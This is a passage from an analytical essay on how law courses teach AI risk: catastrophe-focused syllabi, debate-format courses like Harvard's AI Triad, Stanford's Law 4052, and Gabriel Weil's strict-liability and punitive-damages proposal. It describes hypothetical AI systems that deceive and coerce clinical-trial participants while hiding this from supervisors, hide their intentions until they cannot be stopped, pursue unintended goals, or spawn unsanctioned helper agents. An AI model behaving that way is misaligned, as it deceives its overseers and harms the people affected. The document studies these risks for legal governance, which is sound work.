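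Frazier wants to build a field with a group of scholars who teach AI safety, more research on the law of AI risk, and more early-career professionals eager to work on it. In VentureBeat's interview *How should AI be governed?*, he gave another reason for building it, that "a pretty exclusive group" had dominated discussion of AI policy. He wanted students at St. Thomas as well as Harvard to be able to take part, and said a Tanzanian member of parliament had pressed scholars to involve people from the global south.

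The H2O catalogue dates the template to 2023, and the chapter on areas of law includes an article from September 26 of that year, so Frazier or his contributors were still adding readings that autumn. Several of the chapter's exercises are marked only "TBD". LawAI's *Kevin Frazier*, a profile from his time as a fellow there, calls the template the first open-source syllabus on law and AI and says he supplemented it with recorded lectures. It is unclear who has taught from it, and neither VentureBeat nor LawAI names a school that adopted it. Frazier invited instructors to publish their own versions and join a mailing list, but according to the introduction, the list still has not formally launched. Instructors could have copied the template without telling anyone, so its influence may be anywhere from negligible to considerable.

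Frazier's public emphasis has changed since then. In June 2023 he wrote an opinion piece, *Avoiding disaster by mandating AI testing*. He later moved to the University of Texas, where he studies how regulation can speed up the adoption of AI, according to his Texas Law profile, *Kevin Frazier*. His programme keeps an inventory of beneficial uses of AI. *Rewriting the Rules* (Seeligson, 2026) reports that he wants policy that "embraces AI innovation" and doesn't slow it to the law's current pace.

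Frazier still writes about advanced AI, including recent work on a voluntary scheme for vetting frontier models before release and on whether a private body could constitutionally oversee them. He doesn't seem to have said why his emphasis changed, or whether he would still begin a course with catastrophic risk. The change doesn't refute the template's arguments, but anyone who cites the template as Frazier's view should give its date.

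### Lessig and Goldsmith's course at Harvard

Lessig and Goldsmith called their course Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies. According to Harvard Law School, they built it around cybersecurity, lawful government surveillance, and government powers to prepare for and respond to a crisis. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, helped teach several classes, and guest speakers joined each one.

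These areas would all matter if someone stole a dangerous model. Cybersecurity law bears on who had to protect it, surveillance law limits how far the government can go in watching for its use, and crisis powers determine who can order a company to shut something down. This connection is an interpretation of the outline, since the school's article doesn't list sessions or readings.

Lessig describes two kinds of threat. "Bad man" threats come from people who use AI for terrible purposes, such as making bioweapons, disrupting economies or committing massive fraud. The "runaway threat" is that people will lose control of AI systems as they become superintelligent. He says the course aimed to find out what existing and future law could do about these threats without stifling innovation or violating free speech.

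He also compares AI with nuclear weapons and thinks AI may be harder to contain. Governments understood the nuclear threat and could identify who had the weapons, he says, but nobody yet knows what the risks of AI are or whether anyone can control them. Private companies as well as states are developing AI, which makes a treaty between governments less useful. These difficulties are a reason to study the subject early, but they also make it harder to teach than the law of nuclear weapons, where students have the basic facts. Here students have to analyse legal powers over a danger that their own instructor says nobody understands.

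Jonathan Zittrain, who helped plan the course, puts more weight on the uncertainty. He says experts don't agree about AI's current abilities or where they are heading. Nobody has taken responsibility for questions such as who should bear the risks, or how much to act in advance rather than wait for more certainty. He thinks Harvard's law students can help answer them. The article doesn't quote Goldsmith or give his reasons for creating the course.

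Two students described the course to their own school's news service, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality. Sophia Heimowitz, who knew little about AI beforehand, said she came away with a better idea of how it works, which laws already apply and where there may be serious gaps. She was most interested in forgeries that nobody can tell from the real thing, which are already a harm. Rivka Kosowsky expected AI to be part of her career whatever she did. Heimowitz's answer shows that a course on national emergencies can lead a student to a problem that courts deal with now. Lessig and Goldsmith plan to teach the course again.

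A national security course on AI can also give little attention to loss of control. Texas Law's *AI Law Courses Introduced* (2024) describes a spring 2025 course by Adam Klein and Julissa Milligan Walsh on intelligence, law enforcement, AI-enabled weapons, terrorism and competition with China. The announcement presents AI mainly as a tool of states and terrorists, and doesn't mention systems that escape their operators' control.

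### The recruitment objection

The recruitment objection is that a course that starts from catastrophe enlists students in a cause instead of teaching them to test the cause's claims. No critic seems to have published this objection to Frazier's template or the Harvard course by name, but parts of the template support it. Frazier states as a premise that AI poses "substantial, potentially existential risks", and he wants graduates who are eager to work on AI safety. One guiding question is how recent developments in AI make cyberattacks an existential risk, which assumes that they do. A note beside an optional article on scepticism about superintelligence suggests that the class discuss how to "possibly combat it".

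The template's link to the Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI, adds to the suspicion of bias. Frazier thanks the organisation for encouraging the work. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* describes the organisation's aim as reducing existential risk and traces its origin to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. This explains why someone might look for bias in the template, but they would have to examine the readings and assignments to find out whether there is any.

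Some exercises ask students to test the claims. The same chapter asks whether disinformation is an existential risk and assigns part of a thesis on how far cyberattacks could cause a global catastrophe. Another exercise has students judge whether a scholar described the risk of disinformation accurately. Frazier also asks whether the First Amendment might undermine efforts to reduce AI risks, a question that someone who only wanted to recruit students would probably leave out.

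A second reply is that every course starts from some premise. Weuts and colleagues want justice in every module of an AI ethics course, and few people would call that recruitment. Another reading group on Open Casebook covers self-driving cars and risk scores in the justice system. Its description mentions that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking have called AI an existential threat, then turns to current questions with the words "Whether or not that's true". Its students don't test the claim either. Catastrophe courses therefore aren't alone in having premises, but that is no reason to leave those premises unexamined.

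Peter Salib's course at the University of Houston offers a better reply by showing how to avoid the problem. Salib co-wrote the same research agenda as Frazier, and Manifund, a funding site, lists them and Arbel as the team behind a proposed symposium on AI safety. If commitment to the field turned teaching into recruitment, his course should show it. His sample syllabus for fall 2026, *Law and Artificial Intelligence* (Salib, 2026), gives "AI catastrophe" six of the 18 classes before the student presentations, after classes on policing, discrimination, copyright and work. Salib tells students that he will often ask them to argue positions they may disagree with, and he bans them from attributing classmates' remarks outside the room. Students who think talk of extinction is nonsense can say so, and may also have to defend the opposite view.

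Salib's readings on catastrophe include a survey of AI researchers and a forecasting study, which give students estimates to compare. But no title in that part of the syllabus suggests an argument that the risk is small. A sceptical student would have to work out much of that case alone, unless Salib presents it in class.

The objection is strongest against the template's main assignment. Students have to identify a risk and propose ways to reduce it, so a student who concluded that a risk was too unlikely to justify a new law would have trouble meeting the requirements. Frazier rewards thorough analysis of the risk but doesn't give students the option to recommend doing nothing. An instructor could fix this by accepting a memo that advises an official to reject a proposed safety law and grading it by the same standards as the others.

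## The case for teaching the disagreement itself

A student who wants to advise an official to reject an AI safety law has to know why some well-informed people think the risk is small and what the law's supporters would reply. Some teachers have made this dispute the subject of a whole course. They present competing views of what AI is and where it is heading, and students look for the assumptions behind each one. The classes cover both present-day harms and catastrophic risk as parts of an argument that the instructor doesn't settle in advance.

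One reason to teach the disagreement is that Bengio and colleagues found experts differ widely on the likelihood of losing control of AI, so an instructor who gives the subject half the term, or no time at all, has in effect taken a side.

### Harvard's AI Triad course

Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a spring 2026 course subtitled "The AI Triad", centres on three groups that shape public debate. Accelerationists generally believe that AI will dramatically improve human life. Safetyists worry about catastrophic or existential risks. Skeptics doubt that AI will change as much as the other two groups expect, and want to focus on existing problems such as software that reproduces old biases. The skeptics' view is close to that of teachers who put present-day harms first, and the safetyists' view is close to the one Frazier expressed in 2023. Accelerationists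 add the worry that slowing AI down could itself be a serious mistake.

The school says it offers the course because people start from such different premises that they can't even agree on what AI is. They also differ in their moral commitments, their tolerance for risk and their beliefs about how far AI can go. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, puts it more bluntly in *AI Triad*, its announcement of a related public event, where it writes that the camps too often "speak past one another".

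An invented bill shows what students would look for. Suppose Congress considers requiring a licence to train a very large AI model. A safetyist might support the bill, assuming that nobody could repair the damage from a dangerous model. An accelerationist might oppose it because a two-year delay could mean two more years without new medicines. A skeptic might also oppose it, because only the largest companies could afford the licence and the bill wouldn't help a job applicant rejected by biased software. An amendment that satisfied one of these opponents might well not satisfy the other.

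The Harvard course begins with an intensive technical introduction. Students then hear guests from each camp, analyse legal texts and propose interventions that fit their own idea of the public interest, such as a policy, a technical standard or a new institution. There is no exam, but students can choose to write a paper of at least 20 to 25 pages. They need the instructors' permission to enrol, and the school prefers applicants who have already taken a course on technology. The course is meant for people who plan to work in technology companies, related nonprofits and government bodies, or technology law, so its format may not suit beginners.

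The Berkman Klein Center tried the format in November 2025 with one speaker for each camp. Jonathan Zittrain, the centre's faculty director, moderated. According to *AI Triad*, a summary by the student-run conference platform almamater.at, Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and speculated that it could sustain economic growth of 20% a year. Brian McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, agreed with much of that but thought that even a 10% chance of catastrophe called for precautions, just as a 10% chance of a crash would put people off boarding a plane. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with corporate power, objected that the word "transformational" hides assumptions. She argued that a decade of consolidation among a few giant companies had set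 AI's current path, and that society could still choose a different one.

The exchange is a good example of what the course aims to teach. Crawford and McGrail largely agreed about how much AI could change but disagreed about how much risk to accept in pursuing that change. Kak disputed the view they shared, so better estimates of the chance of catastrophe wouldn't have settled her disagreement with either of them.

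It is less clear that the skeptics always get an equal hearing. The Berkman Klein Center's course page, *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, lists an AI governance series of five talks by eight people. Gabriel Weil spoke on using tort law to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and Tyler Whitmer on lawsuits for safe AI. Another talk included Dean Ball, whom Yascha Mounk introduces in the podcast episode *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* as the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. None of the five titles mentions bias, privacy or jobs. Titles are weak evidence of what speakers talked about, and the instructors may have invited other guests to class. Still, the speaker list is useful alongside the course description for judging the course's balance.

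### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Stanford's governance course opens with a similar contrast between two works from 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario about a fictional company that uses AI systems to do AI research. Each generation helps build a better one, so progress speeds up, and AI far beyond human ability arrives by the end of 2027. The systems also develop goals their makers didn't intend. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can control, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

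*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects this picture. In his teaching slides, *AI Policy and the Legal System*, Justin Curl divides their view into a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects on society depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it, and adoption is usually much slower than invention. They also think the outside world limits what any system can do, however clever it is, for example in forecasting events or persuading people. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They recommend making society more resilient to AI accidents and misuse, and oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence is coming.

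The disagreement depends mainly on whether AI systems can take over the work of improving AI. Zittrain describes two views in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Some people think today's leading systems mostly match patterns in what has come before, and so can't make the conceptual leaps that real improvement needs. Others think the systems have absorbed enough human ideas to design and test new kinds of AI quickly, even if their own imagination is limited. Zittrain distrusts anyone with a firm timetable, but he points out that some of the boldest guesses about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true, and that many leaders of AI companies believe they are close to systems that improve themselves.

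Faster research wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still expect hospitals and courts to take decades to change. A teacher could ask students what evidence should move each side. The mechanism in *AI 2027* would look much weaker if AI did most of the research at a leading company for two years and progress didn't speed up. If most hospitals handed diagnosis to a new AI system within a year of its release, the assumption of slow adoption would look poor.

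The two works are an awkward match in form because a story with dates and characters is more memorable than an essay about rates of adoption. Students may therefore remember *AI 2027* better even if they find it less convincing. The pair also leaves out much of the skeptics' position in Harvard's Triad. The two works differ mainly over how fast AI will change the world and whether people will stay in control, so a student could follow that whole debate without learning what happened to the defendants whom COMPAS scored.

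### Twenty lectures at Stanford

In Law 4052 at Stanford's law school, Persily and colleagues tell students to come to each class with considered views on the main claims in the readings, how well they are argued, and whether some alternative is better. This is close to Harvard's method, but most of the course's autumn 2025 lectures dealt with particular rules and technologies.

Lecture 1 required *AI 2027* (71 pages), *AI as Normal Technology* (41 pages) and an essay by Helen Toner on unresolved debates about AI's future (20 pages). The readings that argued for enthusiasm, including the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, were optional. Lecture 2 covered how governments had dealt with nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet. Lecture 3 explained how language models work.

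The next three lectures were mainly about present-day harms. Lecture 4, on bias, introduced technical definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a system to select people from different groups at the same rate, while equalized odds requires it to make errors at the same rate for each group. One of the assigned papers shows that a risk score usually can't meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once, so students had to deal with a conflict of values in a subject that people sometimes treat as settled. Lecture 5 covered disinformation, and Lecture 6 covered privacy, including companies' use of personal data to train models and surveillance with AI.

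Lectures 7 to 9 covered law in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world. The lecture on US law included California's bills on the most capable models, and its guest was Elizabeth Kelly, the former director of the US AI Safety Institute. Lecture 10 was about jobs and competition, and lecture 11 was about chips, data centres and energy. Lecture 12 covered national security, including export controls and the misuse of AI models.

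Lecture 13 covered governance inside companies, including the frameworks in which AI developers commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Lecture 14 was about evaluations, the tests that developers and regulators use to decide whether a model is fit for release. Lecture 15 included the dispute over whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download, and lecture 16 covered copyright and free speech. Lecture 17 was about AI agents, which plan and use tools with little supervision, and what happens when many of them interact. Lecture 18 was about what it means to be human, and lecture 19 returned to antitrust and defamation. Lecture 20 returned to the opening dispute and compared views of AI as an existential risk, a source of great benefits such as the end of diseases, and a "normal" technology.

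Persily and colleagues also assigned opposing readings in the middle of the course. The lecture on jobs paired an article about a coming "white-collar bloodbath" with one in which Nvidia's chief executive predicts that AI will create more jobs. The lecture on being human paired a paper on whether language models can replace people in research studies with one arguing that they cannot. The final lecture had two papers that disagree about how much evidence policymakers should wait for.

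In the law school's catalogue entry for spring 2025, Persily and colleagues said the course would examine how existing law on privacy, intellectual property, civil rights and national security applies to AI. The autumn entry dropped that list and mentioned experts who predict artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, within a decade. Someone who read only the autumn entry might think the course no longer covered privacy and civil rights, though each still had a lecture.

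### Five measures, five answers

The next table applies the five measures of emphasis to Law 4052. The page figures for bias and privacy cover everything listed for those two lectures. The figure for catastrophic risk covers three readings that are clearly about it: *AI 2027*, a 13-page review of the evidence for existential risk, and a 34-page paper on national strategy for superintelligence.

| Measure | Bias | Privacy | Catastrophic risk |
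|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures with the topic in the title | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20, shared with other topics |
| Assigned pages | 218 | 129 | 118 |
| Optional pages | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Place in the term | Week 2 | Week 3 | Weeks 1 and 10 |
| Assessment | Student's choice | Student's choice | Student's choice |

The three subjects appear in about the same number of lecture titles, but bias gets nearly twice as many assigned pages as catastrophic risk, and *AI 2027* alone makes up three-fifths of the catastrophic-risk pages. The ranking depends on which readings are counted. Adding those on companies' safety frameworks (26 pages), risks from groups of AI agents (52 pages), and California's SB 53 with two papers on thresholds for regulating large models (60 pages) would bring catastrophic risk to 256 pages. Bias should be counted as broadly, and two papers in the final lecture about whose opinions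 language models reflect would bring it to 242. Some of the added readings also deal with ordinary failures, so a gap of 14 pages means very little.

The optional reading changes almost nothing here. The six pages counted in the table are a paper on managing extreme AI risks. The table leaves out a ten-page summary of the first *International AI Safety Report*, which is also on the list, because that report has a wider scope.

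Timing within the term matters most for law students, who could skip the last two lectures. The course returned to its opening debate in the final lecture, so law students may not have revisited it.

Students chose their own topics, so the assignments don't rank the subjects, but the deadlines favoured those taught earlier. Students from outside the law school had to hand in a philosophy paper, worth 30% of the grade, on October 17. By then they had heard only eight lectures, including ones on bias and privacy, and the lecture on existential risk was more than six weeks away. Their last assignment was due two days after that lecture.

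None of the five measures records whether students heard the case against what they read. If two courses each assigned 118 pages on catastrophic risk and only one also assigned *AI as Normal Technology*, the table would look the same. Assessing this approach would require another row for opposing readings.

### DPI-685 at the Kennedy School

Harvard Kennedy School takes a looser approach in DPI-685, an introductory course with no prerequisites. Its description lists privacy and fairness alongside artificial general intelligence, "autonomous R&D" (AI systems that carry out research on their own) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Students learn how modern AI works, read primary governance documents and write their own proposals. The course also treats evaluations as governance tools, so it could cover both tests for bias and tests for help with weapons under that topic.

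The school organises this material by risk and by policy tool, and doesn't mention rival camps. It promises to take up normative questions, such as what people want from AI systems and what they are willing to risk. Students could discuss those questions without deciding whether they are safetyists or skeptics. But a list of risks can hide a dispute about whether some of them belong on it. If fairness and AI-assisted weapons get a week each, a student may assume the evidence for both is of the same kind.

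### When equal time misleads

That assumption is an example of false balance, which means giving a weak claim the same standing as a strong one. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and adjunct lecturer at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and he likened it to aliens landing tomorrow. He wasn't discussing courses, but if he is right, almost any Triad course is an example of false balance, because giving safetyists a third of the term gives them credibility they haven't earned.

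Kaplan's position is harder to apply because his own list of real dangers includes biological warfare, which AI could make more likely by helping people build weapons. A course could drop the scenario in which AI decides to kill everyone and still need several classes on catastrophic risk.

Equal time could also leave students more confused. Lily Hu and Sobel (2026) write in *Demystifying the AI Discourse* that talk of incalculable risks and unimaginable benefits leaves even them feeling passive and confused, although universities employ both to think about AI. They blame extreme conjectures, contradictory claims from the same people, demands for urgent action with little attention to history, and problems that nobody can solve as stated. A teacher who invites one guest to predict extinction and another to predict abundance might reproduce all of this in the classroom.

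Hu and Sobel's remedy is close to what Harvard is trying to do, though. They want to identify the premises and rhetorical strategies that make the debate so hard to follow, and they expect that some other AI problems will then be fairly easy to evaluate. That gives teachers a reason to examine extreme claims closely, and also a reason not to spend the whole term on them.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard Kennedy School, complained in the Harvard Gazette podcast *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024) that people describe AI's promises in specific terms but leave its threats vague. A teacher could require every camp to be equally specific about who gets hurt or helped, by what steps, and what evidence would count against the claim. *AI 2027* does fairly well by this standard because it gives dates. A guest who said only that AI "could end humanity" or "will cure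 disease" would do badly.

The usual examples of false balance, such as a climate scientist debating someone who denies that the planet is warming, involve questions on which nearly all experts agree. Experts disagree about loss of control, so presenting several views of it is accurate. Teachers should be less even-handed where good data exist. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, for example, gives students error rates to examine, and an instructor has no duty to find someone who denies that the software ever made a mistake. How much risk of catastrophe a society should accept in return for new medicines is partly a question of values, so a range of speakers makes sense there. The false-balance objection is a good reason to tell students which kind of question they are discussing, but not to drop the rival views.

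### Sorting people into camps

Many people don't fit the three camps, though the camps are easy to remember. According to Mounk, Kaplan has at times argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. That is an odd position for a skeptic, yet Kaplan dismisses the safetyists' main fear. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, asks in Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026) how to protect job applicants from biased AI, which sounds like the skeptics' agenda. But she also mentions AI agents that "run amok" and wants regulation in place before something horrible happens, as many safetyists do.

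Journalists who mapped the debate in September 2026 divided it differently from Harvard's three-group scheme. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates people who want faster AI for everyone's benefit from a "tech right" that wants the United States to beat China. It also describes a populist right that fears the power of AI companies, a group with no obvious place in Harvard's scheme. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* adds a cautious middle of large companies. It puts Dario Amodei among the "doomers", even though he runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI.

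Labels can also bias readers against the people they describe. In September 2026, Harvard Law Today publicised a Harvard Law School course on the "values, incentives, and anxieties" behind AI under the headline *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026). An alarmist exaggerates danger, so a reader who accepts the word has already decided against the safetyists. "Idealist" is also slightly dismissive of someone who expects AI to cure diseases. An editor may have chosen the headline, but students who see it will read those words before they hear the arguments.

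Zittrain seems to treat the camps as a rough sketch. At the 2025 event he invited people to improve the terms, then asked the audience to hum for the camp they agreed with. Some were unsure, and some hummed for more than one. Among the speakers, McGrail, the safetyist, agreed with Kak that concentrated power was a major threat and suggested that antitrust enforcement might help, which students who had sorted the speakers by camp might not have expected.

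Curl replaces the camps with two questions: whether AI is good or bad, and whether it is unprecedented or comparable to something like the internet. Accelerationists think it is good and unprecedented, safetyists think it is bad and unprecedented, and skeptics think it is bad but familiar. A fourth group, which Curl calls "normalists", thinks AI is familiar and mostly good. The grid still simplifies, because it leaves out Kak's main question, which is who controls AI. But a student can disagree with one answer without joining a different camp, and a class can add a third question when two aren't enough. This approach seems better than a fixed list of names, at least after the first week.

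### Breadth without depth

A course that covers every view may leave too little time to understand any of them. In Law 4052, the bias lecture had 218 pages of reading for a 90-minute class, including a 92-page article on racial equity in criminal justice that could fill a week by itself. A student might finish such a course able to explain what safetyists and skeptics believe but unable to bring a discrimination claim or judge a safety test.

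The philosopher Dan Williams gives a reason to accept some of this drawback. He told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that AI doesn't suit highly specialised study, because its economic, political and psychological effects influence one another. Someone who studies how AI changes public debate, for instance, also has to understand how AI companies make money. But Williams was talking about research and writing, and a researcher has years to learn several fields, while a law student may have 20 lectures.

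Harvard's Triad course deals with the problem partly by admitting students who have already taken a technology course and so need less time on the basics. It also spends the whole term on one dispute, which lets it cover a broad range of viewpoints on a fairly narrow subject. The objection applies more strongly to DPI-685 because it admits beginners and promises "broad exposure" to many topics. It may work best as a first course, followed by classes on discrimination law or model evaluations.

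Students can also gain depth by arguing a position. David Colarusso's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* describes a Suffolk University course for autumn 2026 in which students act out six cases that could set precedents, each from trial to appeal. They play lawyers, judges and jurors, as well as legislators and advisers in debates on AI bills. A student who has to defend a company against a claim of biased hiring must know the facts and the law well enough to answer an opponent.

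Simulated trials suit present-day harms better than extinction because a trial needs a plaintiff, but a simulated legislative hearing could cover both. Students could take opposite sides on a bill to license frontier AI, with one side citing *AI 2027* and the other *AI as Normal Technology*, and swap sides the following week.

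## How courses teach loss of control, weapons uplift and power concentration

A mock hearing on a frontier AI bill works only if students can say what the bill would require someone to do. They can't amend a statement as general as "AI might escape human control". If a class never gets beyond such statements, Jasanoff's complaint that people leave AI's threats vague applies to the class too, and a sceptical dean could fairly ask why a policy school should teach the subject.

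A reasonable test of serious treatment is whether students have to name a decision-maker with the authority to act, the legal instrument it would use, what would be lost by using it, and how it would most likely fail. Students can easily name all four in the Rite Aid case. The Federal Trade Commission acted under the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and the chain lost a tool it had used against shoplifters. The most likely failure is that an order against one chain does not restrict other stores.

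In Frazier's threat exercises, students already identify an actor and a legal basis. A proposal's cost and possible failure matter just as much, because considering them allows a student to conclude that the proposal isn't worth adopting. A risk can pass the test and still be very unlikely, since the test only shows that a policy class has something to work on.

Outsiders can seldom apply the test using only a list of sessions. The *Course Schedule* for one university course on AI in spring 2026 has a single class called "Singularities, xRisk, & AGI" ("xRisk" is short for existential risk), with a debate two days later. Students might spend that class drafting a statute or discussing whether machines will replace people. Learning objectives are more informative. In *AI Governance & Liability*, one week of a reading programme on MIT's website, participants are expected to compare negligence,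 strict liability and state statutes, and to explain the strengths and limits of controlling access to computing power. These objectives cover instruments and some of their failures, but not who should adopt them.

### Loss of control and the law of accidents

The same MIT reading list recommends work by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who wants to use tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as careless driving, to address catastrophic AI risk. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) starts from the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. AI developers profit from their models while strangers bear much of the risk. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, he imagines a system with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world,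 a bet that would on average benefit the company but harm the world.

Ordinary negligence law would do little to change the company's decision. A claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so there may be no such precaution, and courts don't normally count not building the system as one. Weil compares this to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

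Weil's first proposed change is therefore strict liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm even if the developer was careful. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Weil thinks they could extend it to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities, but he doesn't expect them to do so unprompted.

Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Weil believes insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

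Weil's second change is to charge for catastrophic risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. A jury awards them $10 million in total compensation. It also finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. That $2 billion is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

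Only accidents related to the catastrophic risk would bring punitive damages. Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* measures this relationship as an elasticity. If precautions that halve the harm from an accident would also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Teaching an AI system not to deceive its supervisors should have a high elasticity, while fixing a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy should have one close to zero.

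The full formula for one claimant's punitive damages is:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's compensable harm, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP is the elasticity for the claimant's injury, and EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. The formula divides the cost of the catastrophic risk among the claimants, with larger shares for those whose injuries are more closely tied to that risk.

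Strict liability has an advantage over detailed safety rules, because a legislature doesn't have to know which precautions work. The developer has to find them, and it probably knows more about its own system than Congress does. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $100 million. The model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that a court can deal with, which would do $50 million of harm.

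Courts can award damages for the catastrophic risk only if the smaller accident happens, which has a 1 in 100 chance. For the developer to pay the full $100 million on average, the punitive damages have to be 100 times as large, or $10 billion. A developer that expects such a judgment would spend $30 million on a safeguard that halves the catastrophic risk, because the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by $50 million.

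The award needed depends heavily on how likely the smaller accident is.

| Chance of the related accident | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion |

Weil's clinical trial example leaves this step out. The punitive damages there equal the expected catastrophic loss of $2 billion, which is the right amount only if the accident was certain to happen. His formula gives different results depending on how a jury interprets CT. If CT is the harm expected before release, it is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, and the total award is $10 billion (assuming that every claimant has the average elasticity). But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm that the system has actually done. CT would then be $50 million, and the total award would be only $100 million. A developer with a 1 in 100 chance of paying that would expect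 to lose $1 million, or 1% of the risk it created. Students could find this discrepancy with a calculator and then discuss which interpretation a legislature should write into law.

### When there is no warning accident

The main objection to Weil's proposal is that useful accidents may be too rare. At odds of 1 in 1,000, the award in the table is $100 billion, ten times what he thinks insurers usually cover. The proposal is meant to make the developer pay in such a case, but the developer would go bankrupt. A system that hid its intentions until nobody could stop it might also cause no smaller accident beforehand.

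Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the underlying danger. Weil concedes this in a discussion below his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says it is why the formula should put so much weight on elasticity. That helps only if a jury can estimate elasticity, which would be hard even for specialists. He answers the worry about rarity better, arguing that the threat of damages can change a company's behaviour even if no court ever awards them. But this works only if the company believes an accident is reasonably likely. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, though he accepts that other policies would be needed if one arose.

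The proposal also faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and a careful developer has shown neither. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The awards in the worked example and in Weil's clinical trial are each 200 times the compensation. Weil expects little from the courts and prefers legislation, which could also give companies fair warning of what they might owe.

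Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance in proportion to their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer that dismissed the risk would then have to persuade an insurer, which has its own money at stake. This works only if someone is willing to sell the insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a press report that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Those policies cover ordinary businesses, so frontier developers might still find specialist cover. If they couldn't, a law requiring insurance would in effect be a ban.

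*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows from nuclear power law and proposes strict liability for AI developers, capped so that insurers know the most they could have to pay. Weil rejects the nuclear model because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI. He wants developers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) questions whether punitive damages would show developers clearly what to fix, and favors government insurance with risk-based premiums. The choice between the two depends partly on whether a government agency could price the risk better than a jury.

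Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make it much more expensive for people to insure against injury. If the gain in safety is small, strict liability could therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect, a risk that a class could easily overlook.

A student could now fill in all four parts of the test. A state legislature passes a law on strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. The law delays some useful products and raises their prices. It fails if catastrophes come without smaller accidents first. Someone who thinks this is likely has a good reason to vote against the bill, even if they are very worried about loss of control.

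### Why an AI agent is not an employee

While Weil tries to influence the company behind an AI system, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) looks at the relationship between the system and its user. Kolt starts from the principal-agent problem, which Arbel and colleagues also use to explain alignment, and adds the law of agency, the rules that apply when one person acts on another's behalf.

Kolt considers a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which tactics are off limits, when the agent should ask permission, or whether it can pass work to other agents. Agency law has default rules for human agents, who usually can't appoint a substitute unless they reasonably believe that the principal agrees or there is an emergency. An AI agent may be able to create helpers on its own, and the user may know even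 less about them than about the agent.

An employer manages staff with pay, supervision and penalties, and Kolt explains why each works badly on an AI agent. A commission motivates a salesperson who wants money, but it would motivate an AI agent only if the developer had made the agent want money, and that interest might conflict with the user's. AI agents also often fail for reasons other than motivation. A customer service agent that invents a refund policy may just be bad at the job.

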